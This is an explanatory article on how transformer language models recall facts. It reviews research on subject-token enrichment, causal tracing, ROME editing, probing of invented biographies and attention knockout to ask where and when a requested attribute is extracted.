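# Factual attributes extracted on demand at the final token in transformers

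## How a transformer answers a question about a fact

Factual recall means completing a statement about the world without consulting a document. A language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, does this when it continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, where they break a fact into a subject (Beats Music), a relation (owned by) and an attribute (Apple). The model stores what it learned in training in its weights, which stay fixed while it runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, want to know how those weights turn a subject and a relation into the right attribute.

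Beats Music has many attributes besides its owner, such as its industry and its country. A model could work out all of them at the name, or none until the question arrives. There is good evidence that the model selects the requested attribute on demand, once the question is available. Writers often confuse this with the claim that the attribute is absent from the model's representation of the subject until then. That claim is true for some facts and false for others, which determines which attributes someone could read from the model's internal state at the name.

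### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, the dominant architecture in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two models that Geva and colleagues studied, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer names are split into several. For example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

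Suppose for simplicity that every word of the Beats Music prompt is one token. The prompt then has five positions: "Beats", "Music", "is", "owned", "by". "Music" is the subject token, meaning the last token of the subject's name, which is the first position where the whole name is available. The final token is "by", where the model predicts the next word.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used, 28 in GPT-J). Each layer computes two updates for every position and adds them to what is already there:

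$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are the outputs of the layer's attention part and its feed-forward part, or MLP. The vector at a position, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because the components of every layer read from it and add to it, while it does no processing itself. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

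At the end the model multiplies the vector at the final position $N$ by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the scores are a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out:

$$x_N^{L} W_U = x_N^{0} W_U + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_N^{\ell} W_U + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_N^{\ell} W_U$$

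This lets a researcher take the score of "Apple" at "by" and measure how much each component added to it directly. (Both equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the bookkeeping but not the argument.)

The MLP works on one position at a time:

$$m_i^{\ell} = g\big((x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell})\, W_{\text{in}}\big)\, W_{\text{out}}$$

where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. Many researchers read this formula as a lookup table. Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ detects some pattern in the incoming vector, and when the pattern is present the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ goes into the residual stream. An MLP at "Music" could thus respond to the pattern for the company Beats Music and add vectors associated with the company. But the token "Beats" sits at another position, and the MLP cannot reach it. Attention has to bring that information over first.

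### The two jobs of an attention head

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each layer has a number of attention heads working in parallel, and the attention output $a_i^{\ell}$ is the sum of what they write. A single head $h$ writes

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\; x_j^{\ell-1}\, W_{VO}^{h}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}^{h} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{(x_i^{\ell-1} W_Q^{h})\,(x_j^{\ell-1} W_K^{h})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

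The right-hand formula describes how the head chooses where to attend. The head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it may read, and a good match yields a large attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The constant $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The weights from any one position add up to one. The left-hand formula describes how the head copies information. The head multiplies the vector at each source position by a fixed matrix $W_{VO}$, the value-output map, weights the results by $\alpha_{ij}$, and adds them to the residual stream at the current position.

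Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head attends is separable from what it moves. Once the attention weight is set, the head's contribution from a source position depends only on that source. If a head at "by" puts a weight of 0.7 on "Music", it adds 0.7 times $x_{\text{Music}} W_{VO}$. The words "is owned by" can change the weight but not the vector it multiplies. The model therefore needs another way to select the owner rather than the industry, such as different heads with different maps, or further processing at the final token.

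In very small models, this separation causes visible errors. Elhage and colleagues found that a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Deeper models have more ways to avoid these errors, because earlier layers can change the vectors from which a later head computes its queries and keys.

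It is also easier to study where a head reads than what it moves. Plotting the head's attention weights shows where it reads. The content it moves is a dense vector whose individual numbers have no obvious meaning, which is why *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a proposal for more readable transformers, calls this half of the head opaque. A large weight from "by" to "Music" therefore shows that the head moved something, but not whether it moved "Apple".

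### The causal mask and what it rules out

In both sums above, $j$ runs only up to $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Implementations add minus infinity to the score of every later position before the softmax, which makes the weights of those positions exactly zero. Training requires the mask because the model learns to predict the next token at every position at once, and without the mask it could copy each answer from the next position.

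The vector at "Music" is identical at every layer for "Beats Music is owned by", "Beats Music was founded in" and the bare name, because no later token can affect it. Before the first layer, the vector at each token depends only on that token and its position. In every layer, the attention heads at a token read only the vectors at that token and earlier ones, and the MLP reads only the vector at that token. The vector at "Music" can therefore depend only on "Beats" and "Music".

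Training and scale don't change this. Newer models use modified components, such as Llama 3's grouped-query attention and DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts layers, but the argument still holds as long as their attention is causal.

So if "Apple" is present at the subject token, the model put it there without regard to the question. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) likewise notes that enrichment, the addition of subject-related attributes to the residual stream at the subject token, happens before the relation is available. This is early, or eager, computation, whereas on-demand, or lazy, computation can start only at "is" or a later position.

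Tokens before the final one, such as "is" and "owned", can also attend to "Music". Chughtai and colleagues saw signs that information about the subject does spread to the tokens of the relation, though they did not study this rigorously. What a head can read also depends on its layer. A head in layer 20 at "by" reads the vector at "Music" as it stood after layer 19, so it can't use an attribute that first appears there at layer 25.

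The argument also depends on word order. In "Who owns Beats Music?" the question words come before the name, so the mask lets them influence everything at the subject token. Any other text before the name can do the same.

### Tools for reading and intervening

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property $y$ from a model's internal vectors. It computes $\hat{y} = g(Wx + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $g$ converts scores into a prediction. To test whether a company's owner is decodable, a researcher would collect the vectors at the last token of many company names, label each with the owner, train the probe on some companies and test it on others. High accuracy means the owner is decodable, but low accuracy means either that the information is missing or that the probe is too weak to decode it.

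The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's own output matrix, $x_i^{\ell} W_U$, to get a ranking of words. This works only where the intermediate layers use the same format as the final layer, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's tuned lens learns a correction for each layer.

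In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a chosen vector with one from another run, and measures how much the output changes. For instance, the researcher might replace the vector at "Music" with the vector at "Instagram" from "Instagram is owned by" and check whether the prediction shifts from Apple towards Facebook or Meta.

Attention knockout blocks the direct flow of information from one position to another. Geva and colleagues, who introduced it for this problem, set the attention weight from one position to another to zero in every head across a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Because only attention moves information between positions, a sharp fall indicates that needed information passes directly between those two positions at about that depth. The method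 does not identify that information, and a small fall may only mean that the information can also pass through another position.

The first two tools decode properties, but decoding a property doesn't show that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the shortcomings of probes in *Probing Classifiers*. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) identifies the main one as the method being correlational, so the model may not use what the probe finds. The information can be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it.

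A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may be detecting which word is present. Similarly, an ownership probe could learn that most makers of consumer electronics in its data belong to Apple, and get Beats Music right for that reason.

Interventions come closer than probes to showing that a model uses a piece of information. A researcher can erase the direction a probe has found and check whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, and the erasure removed nothing else, the model was using the information. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may have been using it even if its answers do not get worse, since a second copy or another pathway can make up for the loss.

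### Where the answer could come from

The mask settles that the vector at "Music" cannot depend on the question. It does not settle what the vector contains by the time heads at "by" read it. There are three possibilities:

- The attribute is written at the subject token in readable form. Some component has added a direction that stands for Apple, and a linear probe or the logit lens picks it up.
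- The attribute is at the subject token in a form that a simple probe misses, for example in a nonlinear code.
- The attribute is not at the subject token. The vector there identifies the company, and components at the final token produce "Apple" from that identity together with the relation.

It is hard to tell a hidden attribute from an absent one. The vector at "Music" presumably always identifies the company, so a flexible enough decoder could learn its own table of companies and owners and look the answer up. Its success would show only that "Apple" can be computed from the vector, not that the model had written it there. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes and to test them on names they were not trained on, but simple probes are also the most likely to miss a hidden attribute.

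Attention heads raise the same difficulty inside the model. If a head's value-output map turns the vector at "Music" into one that promotes "Apple", the association could lie in the vector, in the head's weights or partly in each. The classification depends on how much of the result one is willing to attribute to the head, which acts as the decoder.

Patching and knockout alone cannot distinguish the three cases. Overwriting the vector at "Music" should change the answer in all three, since even a model that looks up the owner at the final token needs to receive the identity of the company. Blocking attention from "by" to "Music" should disrupt the answer in all three for the same reason. It is more informative to see when "Apple" rises in the scores at the final token. If it rises with the output of a head reading from "Music", this is evidence that the attribute was already present at the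 subject, although the head's own weights may have supplied it. If it rises only with a later MLP at "by", the attribute may have been absent from the subject, but it could also have been copied from there in a form that did not affect the scores until the MLP converted it.

Selection on demand is compatible with all of these outcomes. If the attribute is readable at the name, the relation determines which of the many attributes available there is selected. If it is hidden, the relation determines which attribute the later layers decode, and if it is absent, which attribute they look up. In each case, "Apple" can become the leading prediction at "by" only after information about ownership has reached that token, so we can't use that order of events to tell the cases apart. A model may also handle different facts in different ways.

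## What is written at the subject token before the question arrives

The idea that a model attaches facts to a name while reading it comes largely from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model that Geva and colleagues later studied. They ran the model three times on each prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which usually ruins the prediction. In the last run they kept the noise but reset one internal vector to its value from the clean run, and let the model finish from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the reset vector carries information that the answer depends on. The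 size of the recovery is the indirect effect of that vector:

$$\text{IE}(x_i^{\ell}) = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ x_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_{*}[o]$$

Here $o$ is the correct answer and $P_{*}$ is its probability in the corrupted run, with or without the reset vector.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Resetting a single vector at the subject token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. This strong effect at the subject token in the middle layers was a new finding, whereas the importance of vectors at the final token just before the prediction was expected. When Meng and colleagues reset only the MLP outputs at the subject token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the outputs of the attention heads there.

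They also reset a vector at the subject token while freezing the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention made no comparable difference. From this they proposed that each MLP in the middle layers receives an encoding of the subject and outputs properties the model has memorised about it. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention heads in the upper layers copy the sum to the final token.

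The tracing results are consistent with this proposal but do not establish it, because patching alone cannot show whether a vector contains the attribute or only identifies the subject. The freezing experiment shows that the MLPs add something needed for the answer, but this may not be the attribute itself. For instance, GPT-J's tokenizer splits "Space Needle" into "Space", "Need" and "le", so the MLPs at "le" may be identifying the landmark from these pieces, retrieving its location, or both.

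*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, except that the earliest attention layers at the subject token also have a strong effect. The paper attributes this to attention heads that recognise a name made of several tokens and join its parts. A further experiment with frozen components suggested that attention was not an important step in recalling facts about the subject.

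### Localization and editing

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by changing a model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of the subject, averaged over texts with different beginnings. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP puts it out at that token. It then changes the matrix $W$ just enough to link the two:

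$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which limits the edit's effect on other facts. The vector $\Lambda$ is proportional to the error that the edit has to correct. After such an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a test set of 10,000 facts. This seems to strongly support the claim that the original fact was in the edited layer.

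Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Editing methods for GPT-J usually change layers between 4 and 9, but many facts had their largest tracing effect elsewhere, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. They then edited each fact at several layers and measured the new answer's gain in probability as a fraction of the largest possible gain. At layer 6, the default for ROME, this measure of success had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing effect (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

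This result may partly reflect a ceiling effect, since ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But they found similar results across five kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening a fact, and four editing methods. In those tests, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model produce the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is the same condition causal tracing creates.

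Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers across several others. If so, ROME's success shows that a layer *could* hold the fact, but is no evidence that the layer held it before the edit. They think causal tracing answers a separate question, about where vectors carry factual information while the model runs, and that it helped reveal the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject token. Editing is therefore poor evidence for or against enrichment, which has to be tested by examining what the vectors contain.

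### The attributes rate

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject token in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to see what it contained. For "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring words include "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". The lists change with depth. At layer 25, the top words for the hockey player Mark Messier are "Jr", "Sr" and "era", which suit almost any man's name. By layer 35, they include "hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Canucks".

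To measure this over many subjects without human raters, they compared the words with Wikipedia. For each subject $s$ they retrieved 100 paragraphs with a standard search algorithm and kept those that contained the exact name in the text or in the title of the page or section, which left between 50 and 60 on average. They split these into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and anything shorter than three characters. The remaining set $A_s$ had about 1,150 tokens on average for GPT-2 XL and 1,070 for GPT-J. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, $T_{50}$, that belong to this set:

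$$\text{attributes rate}(s) = \frac{|T_{50} \cap A_s|}{50}$$

Since each model has about 50,000 tokens, 50 random ones would score about 2%. At the subject token, the rate rises through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it stays much lower at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the final token. The rate is high in the same layers where blocking attention from the final token to the subject does the most damage. Within the subject, the last token matters most. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final token from attending to it but let the final token attend to another subject token, the probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100%.

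Some of the related words could have been present from the start, because a token such as "iPod" has associations of its own. To check this, Geva and colleagues computed the rate for the static embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Using the best-scoring token of each name, they found an average rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. When they instead averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a name, the rates were 4.1% and 11.5%. Most of the related words in the upper layers must therefore come from the layers in between.

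The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so part of the rise could come from more accurate readings rather than new content. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but think it cannot explain the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the lens works best.

### Which components add the related words

To find the source of these words, Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of either the MLPs or the attention heads at the subject token, ten consecutive layers at a time, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early MLP updates cut the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar trend. These early MLPs come before the middle layers identified by causal tracing.

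Geva and colleagues also examined single MLP updates, each the product of one hidden unit and its output vector. For "Beats Music", one of the strongest updates in layer 20 of GPT-2 XL promotes "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud" before the model has read "is owned by". This directly illustrates early computation, but they found such cases by hand and did not count how common they are.

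Removing the early MLPs reduces the related words at the subject token, which shows that enrichment depends on those MLPs. This is slightly weaker than showing that they store every word that disappears. If the early MLPs establish which entity the name refers to, and later layers add the attributes, removing the early MLPs would also eliminate the related words.

The pattern partly holds in newer models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models, including GPT-2, LLaMA 3, Qwen 2.5 and smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model. They used 100 facts that each model completed correctly. In the GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs at the subject token had large effects, as before. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers at the subject token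 had large effects too.

Two follow-up tests disagreed. When Choe and colleagues froze the components with the most concentrated effects to their corrupted outputs, the MLPs mattered far more than attention in every model family. In Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, freezing the MLPs reduced the tracing effect by 84%, while freezing attention reduced it by 8%. They next set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, as Geva and colleagues had done, and counted related words among the model's top 50 outputs. They also accepted words close in meaning to those from Wikipedia, because larger models often express the same thing in other words. Removing early attention greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models. LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion parameters also depended on early attention, even though tracing had pointed to its MLPs, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

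Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models hold a substantial part of their facts in early attention. They attribute the small effect of freezing attention to the other routes that information can take around a frozen layer. Information about "Beats" can reach "Music" only through attention, so a more modest explanation is that, without early attention, the MLPs at "Music" receive too little of the name to identify the company and can't add its attributes. This would account for both the large effect of removing attention and the importance of the MLPs in the freezing test, and it agrees with what *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* proposes for GPT-J. The data don't show which explanation is right, and Choe and colleagues say that the cause of the difference between model families is unclear. In all these families, computation at the subject token prepares the answer before the question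 arrives, but how much of it happens in attention and how much in MLPs seems to vary. The largest model in the comparison has 14 billion parameters, and the newest models date from early 2025.

### Related words and specific attributes

A high attributes rate means that many words connected with the subject are readable at its last token, but not that any given attribute is among them. The set $A_s$ contains every uncommon word that occurs near the subject in Wikipedia, whatever its relation to the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A vector that encoded little more than "Southeast Asian politics" could produce such a list. Likewise, any hockey player's vector would probably score well against the Wikipedia text about Mark Messier.

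The rate also counts only the top 50 words, and the attribute the prompt asks for ranks only around 1,000th on average in the cases where attention later extracts it. That is still high in a vocabulary of 50,000, so the attribute may well be present in a weaker form. But it may also rank high only because words on the same topic generally do.

This is hard to resolve with real subjects because their attributes are correlated, so a probe can predict one from another, as in the earlier example of consumer electronics and Apple.

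### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this difficulty by inventing 100,000 people and choosing their attributes at random. Each person has a unique full name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, all drawn independently. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is determined by the employer. Because the names are unrelated to the attributes, a model can link "Anya Briar Forger" to her employer only by learning that particular fact.

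In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. The first sentence gives the full name and the birth date, and the rest use pronouns. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small transformers from scratch on these texts, mainly a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. The model learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. They then trained it further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. It answered only 9.7% correctly, and did best on birth dates, at 33%. The birth date was the only attribute that always came directly after the name.

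Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to find out why. They froze the model they had trained on biographies and chose six positions in each text, each just before one of the attributes. At each position, they trained a linear classifier on the last layer's vector, along with a small adjustment to the input embeddings, to predict the attributes still to come. With the basic data, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2%, close to guessing, until the position right before the employer's name, where it jumped to 99.5%. The model had evidently learned to derive the employer from the text so far, perhaps from the birth date and university together, instead of linking it to the person.

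Varying the training texts changed this. The researchers reworded each biography several times, shuffled its sentences, or did both. The table shows how accurately probes at the first position, before the text has stated any attribute, predict the first token of the birth city and of the employer. The last column shows the accuracy on questions about people who were not in the question training.

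| Training texts per person | Birth city, first position | Employer, first position | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 5.9% | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One biography, shuffled once | 19.2% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| One biography, shuffled five times | 58.0% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 44.6% | 5.5% | 41% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 100% | 99.9% | 96.6% |
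| *Always guessing the most common value* | 2.5% | 1.5% | |

The accuracy in the second row is misleadingly high. After shuffling, the attribute comes immediately after the first position in one text out of six, and there the model can predict it from the sentence it is reproducing. This alone gives an accuracy of roughly 19%, so there is little sign that the attribute is linked to the name, which fits the 4.4% accuracy on questions. The same effect can't explain the last row, where all six attributes are available almost immediately after the name.

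Replacing pronouns with the full name also had a large effect. With five wordings in a fixed order, it raised the probe's accuracy for the employer at the first position from 5.5% to 98.1%, possibly because each fact then appears right next to the name during training and the model no longer has to connect the two through earlier sentences. Accuracy for the city of work improved less, reaching 58.8%. The city depends only on the employer, so the model can learn it from the employer's name without attaching it to the person.

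The first position in a biography still follows a few words such as "was born on", which could help a probe. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also gave the model only a full name between a start token and an end token, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's vector at the end token. Across training sets, the classifier's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. Where the classifier failed, further training the model on questions generally failed too.

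This is good evidence that a transformer can work out specific attributes from a name before any question arrives. The evidence about the subject token itself is a little less direct, because the probe reads the token after the name, which can attend to the name. The probe also reads the last layer, whereas a head that fetches an attribute for a later token has to read it from an earlier layer. The experiment therefore doesn't show exactly where in the network the attribute first becomes readable.

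How a model stores one person's attributes also depends on the training text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, "celebrities" with five shuffled and reworded biographies each, and left the data on the original group unchanged. The further training used questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original group still rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and the probes showed its attributes more directly linked to the names. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrities did not have this effect. The model apparently learned a general way of storing biographies from the celebrities and applied it to people whose biographies it had seen in only one form.

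In a model trained on the internet, well-covered subjects probably have many attributes readable from the name. A fact that occurs in only one fixed text, or always after some other fact, might not be readable from the name even if the model can recite the text. But the celebrity result makes it hard to predict which case applies to a subject from that subject's coverage alone. The percentages also come from small models trained on very regular texts, so they can't be assumed to hold for large models.

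### Estimating how much a model knows about a subject

In large models, the vector at the subject token also carries information about how much the model knows. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities) to predict this from the name. They gave each model the text "This document describes" followed by a subject. They took the vectors at the subject token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up, rescaled and averaged them into one vector $z$, and computed

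$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned list of weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The target was the share of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly. The data had 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and the researchers tested the probe on subjects that it had not seen in training.

For six models, including GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2, the predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy. The subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, had a correlation of at most 0.32. Gottesman and Geva also trained probes to predict what share of the claims in a model-written biography would be correct. For the two models they tested, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.77, against at most 0.37 for popularity. However, a logarithmic measure of popularity did almost as well as KEEN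 on the biographies by Vicuna 13B (0.65 against 0.66).

KEEN scores also reflected changes in a model's factual knowledge. After Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the scores for those subjects rose, while the scores for others tended to fall.

Unlike the probes on invented biographies, KEEN reads the subject token itself, at a depth from which later layers can still retrieve information. But it predicts only one accuracy score per subject. A correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 leaves more than half of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the score doesn't show which questions the model will get right. A vector could support this prediction by containing the attributes themselves, or by carrying a general signal that the name is familiar, even if the model looks up each attribute only when a question asks for it.

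## How attention moves the requested attribute to the final token

The vector at the subject token can affect the prediction only if attention carries information from it to later tokens. Geva and colleagues measured when this happens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and examined what the attention heads write at the final token. Their prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements that Meng and colleagues built for their editing experiments. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, so the results describe only successful recall.

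### Blocking attention to the subject

Attention knockout extends the causal mask to earlier positions. To stop position $r$ from reading an earlier position $c$ in layer $\ell$, Geva and colleagues set the mask between them to minus infinity in each of the layer's $H$ heads:

$$M_{rc}^{\ell,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } h \in \{1,\dots,H\}$$

Here $M$ is the matrix that the model adds to the attention scores before the softmax. The researchers blocked the final token from attending to the subject's tokens, the other tokens before it, or itself. In each case, they moved the window of blocked layers through the network to find where blocking impaired the prediction most.

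In the middle and upper layers, blocking the subject reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. In "Beats Music is owned by", the final token therefore receives information about ownership before it receives the relevant information from the subject. A gradient-based estimate of each token's contribution at each layer showed a similar pattern. The relation's tokens contributed mainly in the first few layers, and the subject's tokens contributed until about two thirds of the way up.

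The pattern held for windows of 1 to 21 layers, although larger windows did more damage. The one exception was in GPT-2 XL, where blocking the relation in a single layer had no clear effect, possibly because that information arrives over several layers.

Blocking one position also changes how much a head reads from the others, because its weights must add up to one. If a head had a weight of 0.7 on the subject, blocking the subject makes the weights on all other positions more than three times as large. This may help explain why Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first token of a prompt usually lowers the probability of the answer substantially, whatever the word is. In the Beats Music prompt, the first token belongs to the subject, so part of the 60% drop may have little to do with the subject's information. When they left the first token unblocked, blocking the subject lowered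 the probability by at most 40%. Blocking the relation in layers 5–20 of GPT-J lowered it by less than 5%, compared with about 20% before. The peaks for the relation and the subject still came at different layers.

The first token also complicates the comparison between word orders. In prompts like "The headquarter of WWE is in", most of the relation comes before the subject. Information about the subject still reached the final token in the same layers, but blocking the relation harmed the prediction more, and across all layers. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the first token, which now belongs to the relation. They report that the relation's information arrives before the subject's in both word orders, though this sequence is harder to see when the relation's effect is spread over all layers.

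### Knockout in newer models

Later studies support the finding about the subject. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, ran the same test on several sizes of GPT-2, three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral. They also adapted it to Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state through the text instead of using ordinary attention. In every model, the answer depended on information passing directly from the subject to the final token in the upper-middle layers. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) likewise found that the early layers at the name's tokens and the middle to late layers at the final token were important in all the language models it tested.

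The order in which subject and relation information arrives is less consistent. Endy and colleagues found that GPT-2 depended strongly on the relation's tokens in very early layers, whereas the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. They do not list early dependence on the relation among the features that all their transformers share. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blocked six layers at a time in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B and found that the subject and the relation both mattered in layers 10–20.

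Despite this overlap, the relation could still come first within the range. Using the logit lens, Lu and colleagues found that a word for the relation, such as "religion" in a question about Thailand's main religion, was the leading prediction at the final token in 43.3% of English prompts at layer 16. The rate at which the correct answer became the leading prediction rose from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21.

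As a control, *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tests whether blocking attention to a subject also harms answers when the prompt states the fact, in this case that a dog's name is Pepper. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking the final token from attending to "dog" in the question did no harm in any window of layers. Blocking it from attending to "Pepper" removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, but only in the last window. The harm in the other experiments is therefore specific to facts that the model recalls from its weights. The test was not possible on Qwen3.5-2B because some of that model's layers merge all earlier tokens into one running state.

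### Extraction events

Knockout shows that the final token needs something from the subject, but this could be the attribute or only the subject's identity. To find out which, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention output at the final token, $a_N^{\ell}$. They counted an extraction event in layer $\ell$ whenever the highest-scoring word of that output was also the model's final prediction:

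$$\arg\max\big(a_N^{\ell} W_U\big) = \arg\max\big(x_N^{L} W_U\big)$$

They counted events for the MLP output $m_N^{\ell}$ in the same way. The table gives the share of queries with an event in at least one layer, first with normal attention and then with various tokens blocked.

| Output examined | Tokens the final token could not read | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
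| Attention | All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention | The subject token (last token of the name) | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| Attention | All tokens outside the subject, including itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention | Itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Attention | All except the subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Attention | All except itself | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| MLP | None | 31.3% | 41.0% |

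In roughly seven out of ten queries, at least one attention layer writes a vector whose top-ranked word is the answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happens in about two layers per query, in the same part of the network where blocking attention to the subject harms the prediction most. Blocking attention to either the subject or everything outside it cuts GPT-2 XL's extraction rate by more than half. Extraction therefore depends on both, which is consistent with the final token using the relation to obtain an attribute of the subject.

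Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is at the last subject token and the final token, because the rate in GPT-2 XL is still 44.4% when only these two are open. The evidence from GPT-J is weaker, since its rate with only these two open is 34.8%, lower than when everything outside the subject is blocked. GPT-J therefore seems to rely more on the earlier tokens of the name.

In the row where the final token can attend only to itself, a third of the queries in GPT-2 XL still have an extraction event, although no information can arrive from the subject within the blocked layers. The final token presumably received information about the subject in layers below the window, which a head then turned into the answer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge such leakage and blocked several layers at once to reduce it.

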